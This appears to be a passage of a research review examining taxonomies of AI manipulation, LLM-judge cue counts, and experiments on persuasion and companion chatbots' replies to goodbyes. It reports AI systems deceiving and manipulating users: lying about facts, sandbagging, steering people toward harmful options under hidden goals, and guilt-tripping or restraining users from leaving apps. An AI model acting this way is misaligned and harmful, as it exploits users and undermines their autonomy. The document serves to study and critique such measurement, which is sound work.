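The six headings mix psychological routes, such as a user's trust, with things a model does, such as deception. The features are just as mixed. A judge can find flattery in a single reply, but no single reply can establish a capability such as the "ability to generate believable responses irrespective of context". El-Sayed and colleagues wanted to help developers reduce harm, and a capability is a sensible target for a developer, but it is much less useful to someone counting techniques in a transcript.

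### Where the entries came from

El-Sayed and colleagues cite Cialdini for the ideas that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like and that shared interests help people trust each other sooner. Cialdini was writing about people, but El-Sayed and colleagues hypothesize that a model could also build trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests. They say it is still an open question how far people can see an AI as sharing their interests.

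Much of the other evidence under trust and rapport is about whether people like a machine, not whether they do what it suggests. For flattery, El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Fogg and Nass, in which people praised by a computer sometimes thought better of it and of the interaction. They also cite Lee's 2009 paper on flattering computers, "I like you, but I won't listen to you". El-Sayed and colleagues kept only entries with clear links to persuasion in published work, but some of those links depend on an assumption that liking leads to agreement.

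The manipulative strategies come from the widest range of fields. Othering, or dividing people into "us" and "them", comes from studies of discourse, and scapegoating comes from psychological research on how people shift blame. The entry on empty promises draws on a philosopher's account of temptation. Threats and peer pressure come from a 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues on aligning language models.

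Some entries closely resemble older ones but have different sources. Cherry-picking, which covers leaving out relevant information, is part of what Miller called card stacking. El-Sayed and colleagues instead cite a 2022 paper about an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. For false authority, they cite a tweet by the computer scientist Andrew Ng about language models that confidently spout nonsense, along with a paper on the misuse of rhetorical appeals. Partly as a result, their entry is about confident falsehoods, whereas Cialdini's principle of authority also covers following a doctor's correct advice.

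Threats fit awkwardly among the manipulative strategies because they are usually overt. El-Sayed and colleagues treat coercion as separate from persuasion. In a footnote, they describe verbal coercion as using "forceful and threatening verbal tactics" and contrast coercion, which is overt, with manipulation, which relies on covert tactics. Their example of an AI threat is ending the conversation unless the user complies. They could argue that this is too weak to count as coercion because most people could easily resist it, but then the label would depend on how much the user needs the chatbot.

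### Missing principles

The 37 features do not include reciprocity, commitment or scarcity. El-Sayed and colleagues use "reciprocal exchange" to mean that the user and the system reply to each other, not that either feels obliged to return a favour.

Their selection rule doesn't explain these gaps. It favours techniques with published evidence, so it should have favoured the foot-in-the-door technique, which psychologists have tested since 1966. They may have found the three principles less relevant to language models, although they don't say this. If so, later counts suggest they were wrong about commitment, which Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues often found in AI arguments.

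Commitment is also the most serious omission, because El-Sayed and colleagues worry so much about persuasion in small steps. The map has no entry for the foot-in-the-door technique, the best-known example. The closest entry is a model's ability to retain information about a user, which would let it remind her of an earlier promise but also has harmless uses, such as remembering that she is allergic to nuts.

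Scarcity partly returned later as false urgency, one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Although their list grew out of the map, they must have added at least one cue from elsewhere.

### Four names for what other people do

Social conformity pressure shows what can go wrong when a list merges entries from different traditions. Kenton and colleagues wrote about peer pressure, in which a group gets someone to follow its norms. An AI system can't belong to anyone's peer group, so El-Sayed and colleagues adapted the idea. Their version covers suggesting that a user's friends would disapprove of her choice, asserting that most of society would oppose it, and stating what most other people do.

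Older lists separate some of these. Marwell and Schmitt would have classed a warning that friends will disapprove as negative esteem, while a statement about what most people do is Cialdini's social proof. The difference matters because disapproval is an unwelcome consequence of the choice, whereas other people's behaviour can be evidence about whether the choice is a good one.

Suppose a patient tells a clinic's chatbot that she may quit a 12-week physiotherapy course because the exercises hurt, and it replies, "Most patients finish this course." If true, the reply is useful because it suggests that the pain is usually bearable. Four lists have a name for the remark, but the names imply different judgments of it.

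| Name | Where it comes from | Verdict on the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Band wagon | Miller's propaganda devices | It is propaganda, because it urges her to follow the crowd |
| Appeal to popularity | Fallacy lists | It is a bad argument if it is meant as proof, but it may be good evidence |
| Social proof | Cialdini's principles | It is likely to influence her, and it is fair if it is true |
| Social conformity pressure | El-Sayed and colleagues | It is a manipulative strategy, with no exception for true statements |

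Social conformity pressure is therefore as broad as Cialdini's neutral principle, but it is classed as manipulative, which is closer to Miller's view. This conflicts with the paper's own definition of rational persuasion, since a true completion rate is a relevant fact, yet El-Sayed and colleagues write that manipulative strategies "directly contradict the use of reason and rational arguments".

They could reply that the map lists features that can contribute to harm, and that a reply isn't manipulative just because it has one of them. They do say that the exact risk probably depends on how features combine. This is a good defence if a developer is using the map to decide what to monitor, but a weaker one if an evaluator copies the entry into a judge's instructions, because the judge will mark the remark about physiotherapy and raise the model's manipulation score.

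The entry on promises shows how a list can avoid this. El-Sayed and colleagues explain that offering a reward is deceptive only if the reward never comes. They could have added a similar condition to social conformity pressure, for example that the statement is false or irrelevant.

### Ranking the mechanisms by harm

Some mechanisms are more serious than others, so El-Sayed and colleagues rank the six by how likely each is to cause process harm, which is damage to someone's autonomy.

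| Risk of harm | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism; trust and rapport; alteration of the choice environment |
| Lower | Personalisation |

They use gaslighting to explain the top of the ranking. A model that makes a user doubt her sense of reality reduces her autonomy, which is a process harm. She is then more likely to make a poorly informed decision, which can harm her in other ways. Personalisation ranks lowest because adapting a good argument to its audience doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy. A chatbot recommending a train over a car might tell one traveller that the train is faster and another that it pollutes less, and both would learn something true that matters to them.

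The ranking treats true statements sensibly in these cases, since the claims about the train belong in the lowest group and a claim generally has to be false to count as deception. It works less well for the physiotherapy patient. El-Sayed and colleagues rank whole mechanisms, so every feature within a mechanism gets the same rank, and an accurate remark about how many patients finish a course ranks as high as gaslighting.

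Suppose the chatbot instead says, "These exercises have helped thousands of people," and leaves out that they often make her kind of injury worse. The statement is true, but it could badly mislead her. This is cherry-picking, which counts as altering the choice environment and so has only an intermediate rank, below the honest remark.

One feature of personalisation is adapting to a user's personality, and the example given is a model that identifies highly neurotic people and sends them frightening messages. El-Sayed and colleagues recognise that personalisation can make other techniques more effective, but ranking each mechanism separately can't show how much worse two of them are together.

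They say that the ordering "is not an exact science" and that they use it only to decide which mitigations to develop first. That use is reasonable, since a developer with limited time should probably address gaslighting before politeness. Someone scoring individual replies would have to rank the features separately and check whether each reply was true.

### Four lists and their sources

Later lists are shorter. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea of dark patterns from web design to conversations with language models. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in simulated conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) proposed PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used PUPPET's 17 tactics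 to warn people during a conversation.

| List | Entries | What they draw on | Does it exclude neutral uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | 37 features under 6 mechanisms | Psychology, behavioural economics, and research on robots and AI | Sometimes. A true citation of an expert isn't false authority, but a true statement about most people is social conformity pressure |
| Shi and colleagues | 11 patterns in 5 categories | Web design, AI research and reported incidents | Usually, with words such as "exaggerated" and "unwarranted" |
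| Yue and colleagues | 15 strategies in 3 groups | AI research for every entry | Only if the model's written reasoning shows no plan to influence the user |
| PUPPET, by Shen and colleagues | 17 tactics in 3 types | Philosophy of manipulation, information ethics and moral psychology | No, but a separate step asks whether the influence is wrong |

Three earlier tests of language models have also influenced these lists. DarkBench tests for behaviours such as sycophancy and favouring a brand, with a language model as the judge. Shi and colleagues took both behaviours from it for their list. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse to help with unethical persuasion and whether they use unethical strategies themselves. Yue and colleagues cite it for four of their 15 strategies. ChatbotManip, by Contro and colleagues, covers eight strategies in four everyday settings. Shen and colleagues report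 its finding that chatbots often became manipulative even when their instructions seemed harmless.

Researchers borrow from each other, so several lists that share an entry are not independent evidence for it. All four lists in the table include flattery, for instance, but this may only be because the researchers who wrote them had read similar papers.

Yue and colleagues cite a single piece of AI research for each of their 15 strategies. For bluffing, they cite the same Diplomacy paper that El-Sayed and colleagues cite for cherry-picking. For excessive empathy, they cite a paper on language models that tamper with their own rewards. For false urgency, they cite PersuSafety, so a reader who follows the citation finds another test of language models, not Cialdini's work on scarcity or the legal rules on false deadlines.

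This approach gave Yue and colleagues some entries that the older inventories lack, such as strategic sandbagging, in which a model with a definite aim presents itself as neutral or less capable than it is. AI papers can show that models do such things, but usually not whether people fall for them. The older research shows which techniques work when people use them on each other, but it doesn't show which ones a model will use.

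### Learning from incidents

Shi and colleagues relied only partly on published work. They began with patterns from web design and AI research, then compared them with 482 language model or chatbot incidents from two public databases. They added a pattern only when several incidents from different sources had the same structure and the team agreed that no pattern already on the list covered it.

Six of the 11 patterns came from this step. Reports of chatbots posing as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials led to an entry for simulated authority. Users also described assistants that suddenly asked about their relationships or mental health, which led to an entry for unprompted intimacy probing. A list based only on earlier research could easily have missed intimacy probing, because researchers had little reason to study it before chatbots did it.

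But an incident gets into a database only if somebody notices it and objects. Shi and colleagues later interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, showing them one reply that used each pattern and one neutral reply. The participants readily recognised simulated authority and sexual role-play. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, so people are unlikely to report techniques like these, however common they are.

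The paired replies are a good way to keep an entry from covering too much, because the researchers had to decide what the same help would look like without the technique in order to write the neutral version. To write a neutral counterpart to "Most patients finish this course", for example, a writer would first have to decide what, if anything, was wrong with it.

Their definitions are also fairly careful. Praise counts only if it is exaggerated, and agreement only if the model would agree regardless of the facts. The definition of simulated authority is less clear, covering a model that sounds like a doctor or lawyer "without possessing domain expertise or accountability". No chatbot is accountable in the way a doctor is, so the entry could apply to any confident medical answer, even a correct one.

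### Using the model's plan

Yue and colleagues tried to separate innocent remarks from manipulative ones by using the model's reasoning. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model under test gave advice to a simulated user for four turns. Before every reply, it wrote out its reasoning, which the user couldn't see. The judge, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and the replies and scored each strategy from 0 to 10. The researchers instructed it to give points even for "a seemingly neutral suggestion" if the model had planned it as part of a strategy.

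On this approach, "Most patients finish this course" would be innocent if the model had looked up the figure, and manipulative if it had written in its reasoning that the patient was anxious to fit in and that hearing this would keep her paying. The wording of the reply is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Developers can often read a model's reasoning, which isn't possible with a salesman's private thoughts.

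The instructions given to the models all but guaranteed a plan. They described the user's weaknesses, set a hidden target and told the model to write down what it would do next to achieve it. Even a model that intended to reach the target by giving good advice would have written a plan. The judge's instructions also said not to give zeros lightly. Both choices make high scores more likely, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models plan to manipulate when nobody has asked them for a strategy.

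Another result suggests that the judge had trouble telling neutrality from manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependency and 1.03 for emotional blackmail, but rose for strategic sandbagging and tactical deception. Since sandbagging means hiding an aim behind apparent neutrality, a more neutral model can look as though it is hiding something. Yue and colleagues accept that the increases may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation.

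Human annotators didn't agree closely with the judge either. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations. The judge's totals were mostly between 20 and 40 out of a possible 150, while some annotators gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's habits, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.459, which means the judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the adjusted human scores. This is evidence that people and the judge were responding to some of the same things, though Yue and colleagues go further and consider it strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

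The judge found no fact denial, in which a model flatly contradicts a user's account of her own experience, in any of the 13,000 conversations. Fact denial is close to gaslighting, which El-Sayed and colleagues chose as an example of high risk in the 2024 ranking. Milder forms, such as blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity, were fairly common. Yue and colleagues think safety training has discouraged the blatant form. If they are right, ranking techniques only by harm could lead developers to work on something models have almost stopped doing.

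### Separating the tactic from the wrong

Shen and colleagues first ask whether something is manipulation, looking at how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and how far it targets an individual. They then ask separately whether it is wrong, which depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether she can undo her actions and how much power the system has over her. Hinton and Wagemans proposed a similar order for fallacies, describing an argument before judging it.

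In the physiotherapy example, an evaluator could record that the chatbot appealed to a social norm, but that label alone would not settle whether the appeal was manipulative. The evaluator could then ask whether the clinic earns more when patients finish and whether the patient could easily stop later. Answering these questions requires information from outside the conversation, and the answers would not show whether most patients really do finish.

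PUPPET's first step also leaves unclear whether manipulation must be hidden. Shen and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities, but add that an action doesn't need every feature in the taxonomy to count, so an open appeal to a social norm could qualify. Evaluators using the same taxonomy could report very different amounts of manipulation, depending on whether they require the influence to be hidden.

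Smith and colleagues found a practical reason to merge entries. They built a chat window that labels an AI agent's replies with PUPPET tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeal to authority, and tested an early version on 12 people. Participants found 17 tactics easier to understand when the labels were grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. They mostly ignored a panel that listed every tactic labelled so far, and some found it overwhelming. Ordinary users may need broad groups, even though researchers would find them frustrating.

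In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw warnings moved 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't. The warnings named both the tactics and the hidden aim, so the result doesn't show how much the tactic labels contributed. Smith and colleagues worry that poorly calibrated warnings could make people distrust AI advice in general, but the experiment couldn't test this because the agent was manipulative in both groups. They would have to put the same labels on an honest assistant's advice to find out, for example, whether a patient who reads "Most patients finish this course" under a warning about social pressure is more likely to give up treatment that would have helped her.

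## Tests of whether listed cues predict persuasion

If models that used more manipulative cues also changed more minds, developers could test a model for dangerous persuasion before release by counting its cues, without recruiting participants. Akbulut and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

### Policies, funds and supplements

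The studies covered three domains in each country. In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one more powerful and the other less likely to cause side effects.

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative cues, and another third talked to a version with only a covert goal. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign. They learned only afterwards that the campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious.

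Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the persuader's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. A person who moved from 49 to 51 could therefore count as persuaded, while one who moved from 10 to 45 would not.

### Eight cues and their definitions

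Akbulut and colleagues say they drew their eight cues from the 2024 map, although urgency and scarcity are not among the map's 37 features. They chose the cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

| Cue | What the model does | Does the definition require something false or unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have acted wrongly, or would by doing nothing | No |
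| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into "us" and "them" and attributes bad qualities to "them" | Only for scapegoating, which means blaming someone unfairly |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines confidence in information from other people or institutions, such as the news | No |
| Doubt in perception | Questions someone's abilities, views or memory | No |
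| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | Yes |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow the norms of a group | No |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses someone to act by stressing a time limit or creating a sense of scarcity | No |

Two of the names are misleading. "Appeal to fear" requires the judge to decide whether the model exaggerated the danger, which the name doesn't suggest. "False urgency" covers real deadlines as well as invented ones, so a model that truthfully told someone to register to vote because registration closed on Friday could receive this label.

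The researchers checked the LLM judge against human annotations of 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some of them with simulated users. Crowdworkers supplied 5,401 annotations, and experts and the research team supplied others. On clear examples, the judge was 94.8% accurate. It detected 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. On hard examples, its accuracy was 57.3%, and human raters agreed with about 70% of its flags. The hard examples were mostly borderline replies, so these figures don't measure its accuracy in ordinary conversation. The researchers had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't use it to count cues in finance or health.

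### More cues but similar results

Instructing Gemini to use cues raised the share of its policy replies that contained a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common cues.

The instruction had much less effect on participants. The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The last column shows whether the two versions of Gemini differed significantly.

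| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
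| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy domain. None of the three significant differences was in that domain, so more than tripling the share of replies with cues produced no detectable gain in persuasion there.

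A small gain is still possible. The version told to use cues did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes, and the data on flipped policy beliefs are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of nearly 10. The instruction may also have changed more than the cues, because a reply full of guilt appeals has less room for facts, which were an important cause of persuasion in other experiments.

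Comparisons between Gemini and the cards depend on how persuasive the cards were. The finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, which made Gemini look powerful. The health cards were much more effective, perhaps because they looked like focus-group reviews, a form of what Miller called testimonials. Without the instruction to use cues, Gemini strengthened significantly fewer health beliefs than these cards did. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the studies, reports that the AI was least effective on health, but this may be partly because the health cards were so persuasive.

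Effects on beliefs and on actions also differed. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British or American participants to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action.

### Why the correlations don't show cause

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained a particular cue. People were less likely to change them when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it used othering or raised doubts about their environment. No cue was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating.

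These results don't show that guilt fails or that othering works, because the timing of each cue was up to Gemini, which may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Longer conversations also gave it more chances to use any cue, and people who were being persuaded may have talked for longer.

The topic could matter too. One of the American proposals was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. Arguing for this can easily involve questioning the media, which could count as the cue of raising doubts about the user's environment. If people were easier to persuade about broadcasting than about the other topics, this cue would correlate with belief change even if it had no effect.

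King writes that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", but that this needs further research. A better test would randomly assign Gemini to use or avoid one cue in conversations about the same proposal, and keep the facts and length similar. The lack of an association between cues and action is only weak evidence that cues don't affect what people do. Only about 15% of those who talked to Gemini donated, so a small effect would be hard to detect, and errors by the judge would make it harder.

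### Giving an agent a list of strategies

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tests more directly whether having a list makes a persuader more effective. Its 233 participants role-played choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

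The neutral agent tried to help. The hidden-goal agent earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. Another agent had the same goal and scoring, along with 11 strategies from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt trips, urgency, gaslighting and made-up evidence.

A harmful shift in the table means that the participant's preference changed to a harmful option, either from the good option or from a different harmful one.

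| Agent | Harmful shifts on purchases | Harmful shifts on personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. For purchases, its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden-goal agent, but the conclusion is the same.

The hidden goal made a large difference, but adding the list of strategies had no significant effect. With only about 40 people per group, each making three decisions, the experiment could have missed an effect of 10 percentage points in either direction. The paper's discussion claims that the strategies increased the agent's influence over purchases. Average purchase ratings were in that direction, but the two manipulative agents did not differ significantly, and for personal problems the ratings favored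 the agent without the list.

The strategies may still be effective despite this result. The hidden-goal agent had instructions to consider the participant's personality and weaknesses before choosing a strategy, and GPT-4o can use flattery without being given a list. The paper reports how often the agent with the list used each strategy but not how often the other agent did, so we can't tell how different their conversations were. In practice, withholding a list of techniques from a model with a harmful goal is poor protection.

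The agent with the list most often tried to create happy associations with the harmful option, for example by asking the participant to imagine enjoying it. This strategy accounted for 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about personal problems. Guilt trips, gaslighting and urgency together accounted for 8.5% and 7.8%. A judge looking for the eight cues would therefore miss most of what this agent did.

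The list may also have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. On purchases, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 5 of the 38 who talked to the hidden-goal agent. The difference was not significant, and nobody had asked them directly about ulterior motives.

### Detecting tactics and predicting belief change

Shen and colleagues, who proposed the PUPPET taxonomy, tested whether existing detectors could predict how much people's beliefs would change. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the agent had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

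The researchers then gave GPT-4o the prompts from several earlier detection projects and compared its answers with the size of each person's change, ignoring direction. Whether GPT-4o found any of PersuSafety's unethical strategies had a correlation of −0.023 with the size of the change. The correlation was −0.022 for MentalManip, which was built from film dialogue, and 0.039 for CLAIM, which was based on courtroom transcripts. None of these correlations was significant. The only measure that predicted the size of the change was PersuSafety's overall rating of how persuasive a conversation was, and its correlation of 0.137 accounts for about 2% of the variation.

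Shen and colleagues reasonably point out that detecting a tactic and predicting its effect are different tasks. A detector designed for films or courtrooms may also miss the tactics in a conversation about savings. If it does, its failure is only weak evidence about the tactics.

Four language models predicted each person's final rating, and the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. This is much higher than the detectors' correlations, but the comparison isn't fair. The models knew each person's starting rating, which the detectors did not use, and a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The predictions were also less accurate than the correlations suggest. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was wrong by an average of 14 points, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody would change their mind.

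### Rates that depend on the task

Even as a measure of a model's own behaviour, a cue rate found on one task may not hold for another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a poster at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding scored six models in 13,590 scenarios, with tasks that included bargaining, debating and selling a used car. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions allowed or prohibited manipulation, what reward the model would get, and how much manipulation would help it.

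They looked for distorted or withheld information instead of emotional language. In one example, a seller claims that a car has done 90,000 km when the figure in the scenario is 150,000. The sentence would not count as any of the eight cues, but software can identify the lie because it has the true figure.

The models that manipulated most in one task often did not do so in another. Across five of the tasks, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. Zaman and colleagues conclude that there is no general tendency to manipulate. But with only six models, even a correlation of 0.6 can easily arise by chance, so their evidence is limited.

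Instructions had a clearer effect. In the bargaining task, none of the models lied when the prompt prohibited manipulation, but they lied between 30% and 59% of the time when the prompt permitted it. The researchers did not measure whether the lies persuaded people.

Akbulut and colleagues' counts also depended on whether Gemini was talking to real participants or simulated users. With simulated users, 64.5% of replies contained cues when the researchers told the model to use them and 22.3% when they gave it only a goal, about twice the rates with real participants. The researchers suggest that simulated users behave differently, but they were also freer to give the model adversarial instructions when no person would read its replies. When they asked the model only to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%, which is probably a better guide to ordinary advice than the 8.8% from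 a model given a side to argue for.

### Labels as warnings

Labels that don't predict persuasion might still help people resist it. The warnings that Smith and colleagues tested reduced movement towards the agent's harmful aim by 78%, and led people to consider the agent less ethical and its advice more biased. Smith and colleagues had made the agent subtler after an early trial, because participants who could already see that it was manipulative had little reason to read the warnings. One participant in that trial said the labels helped because she had felt pushed "but I didn't know how".

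The tactic labels may not explain the result, because the warnings also revealed the agent's hidden aim, and everyone in the warned group had to read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling people which books were promoted made little difference, which is some evidence that naming the tactics helped, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to show some people only the tactics and others only the aim.

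### Whether a failed attempt still counts

Akbulut and colleagues have a reason to count cues even if the cues don't persuade. They argue that manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to think for herself. A man who invents an illness to get money from a friend has wronged her even if she doesn't believe him. On this view, guilt appeals are still worth counting, even though beliefs changed less often after them.

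The argument is persuasive about manipulation, but a cue is only evidence of it. For instance, flagging a true statement about a deadline doesn't establish that the model wronged anyone.

Failed manipulation also raises a problem about intention. The man in the example wronged his friend because he was trying to deceive her. The 2024 definition leaves out intention, so it can't explain the wrong that way. One answer is that the developer is at fault for knowingly releasing a system that treats people like this. Another is that guilt and pressure are unpleasant whether or not they work, although that would be a different harm from damage to someone's autonomy.

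A cue count measures how often a model's replies contain cues that a judge associates with manipulation, in a particular task and under particular instructions. It can help a developer check whether a new version of a model puts less pressure on users in the same conversations, but it can't replace experiments with people for measuring how much the model influences them. King describes an exploratory threshold that Google DeepMind uses for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. A model could meet that threshold with a cue count of zero if it persuaded people with calm, friendly and false advice.

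## Emotional tactics of companion chatbots

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers read the replies first and then based their categories on them, whereas Akbulut and colleagues took most of their cues from an existing map.

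The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. In very long conversations, the share rose above half. The most absorbed users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go.

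### Six categories from 1,200 goodbyes

In the main audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two researchers then read the replies, agreed on six categories of manipulation and labelled each one.

| Category | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
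|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel that she is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that her leaving hurts it | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses her to answer by asking questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit or reward if she stays | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Talks as if she cannot leave without its permission | 13.4% |
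| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if she had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have belonged to more than one category.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish had none. The main figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. De Freitas and colleagues conclude from Flourish that manipulative design isn't inevitable. One app is enough to support that conclusion, but it can't establish whether Flourish's focus on well-being was the reason it had no manipulative replies.

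The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app, far better than the experts and the LLM judge did on Akbulut and colleagues' hard cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the coders had designed the categories themselves and nobody had picked the replies for difficulty. But the coders also always knew what the user had just said, an advantage that other evaluators could copy. "What are you doing tonight?" is small talk in the middle of a chat, but it may be a way of keeping someone there if it follows a goodbye.

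The most common category is also one of the mildest. A human friend might say "Leaving already?" without any wish to manipulate, and some readers would not count it as manipulation. Role-play also complicates the findings, because on three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably be clingy with any user. The researchers don't know whether the clinginess came from developers' instructions, training or something else.

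### What kept people talking

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 American adults read a farewell and a reply from an imaginary app, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

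| Reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using it | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
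| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five replies kept people significantly longer than the plain goodbye did. The abstract's claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which started near zero. The most effective reply added about 82 seconds. If it worked every day for a year, it would add up to a little over eight hours, but people might learn to ignore it.

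The researchers asked participants about curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, which might explain why they kept chatting. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint about one more thing. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests brief retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

The experiment may have been too short for guilt to work. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. But they did not test the guilt-inducing replies this way, and 15 minutes is little time to form a relationship. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react very differently to "I exist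 solely for you".

Another possible explanation is that many people stayed simply because they don't like to walk away from someone who is still talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative message. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told a pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." Politeness was more common than curiosity or hostility, but the questionnaire did not measure it.

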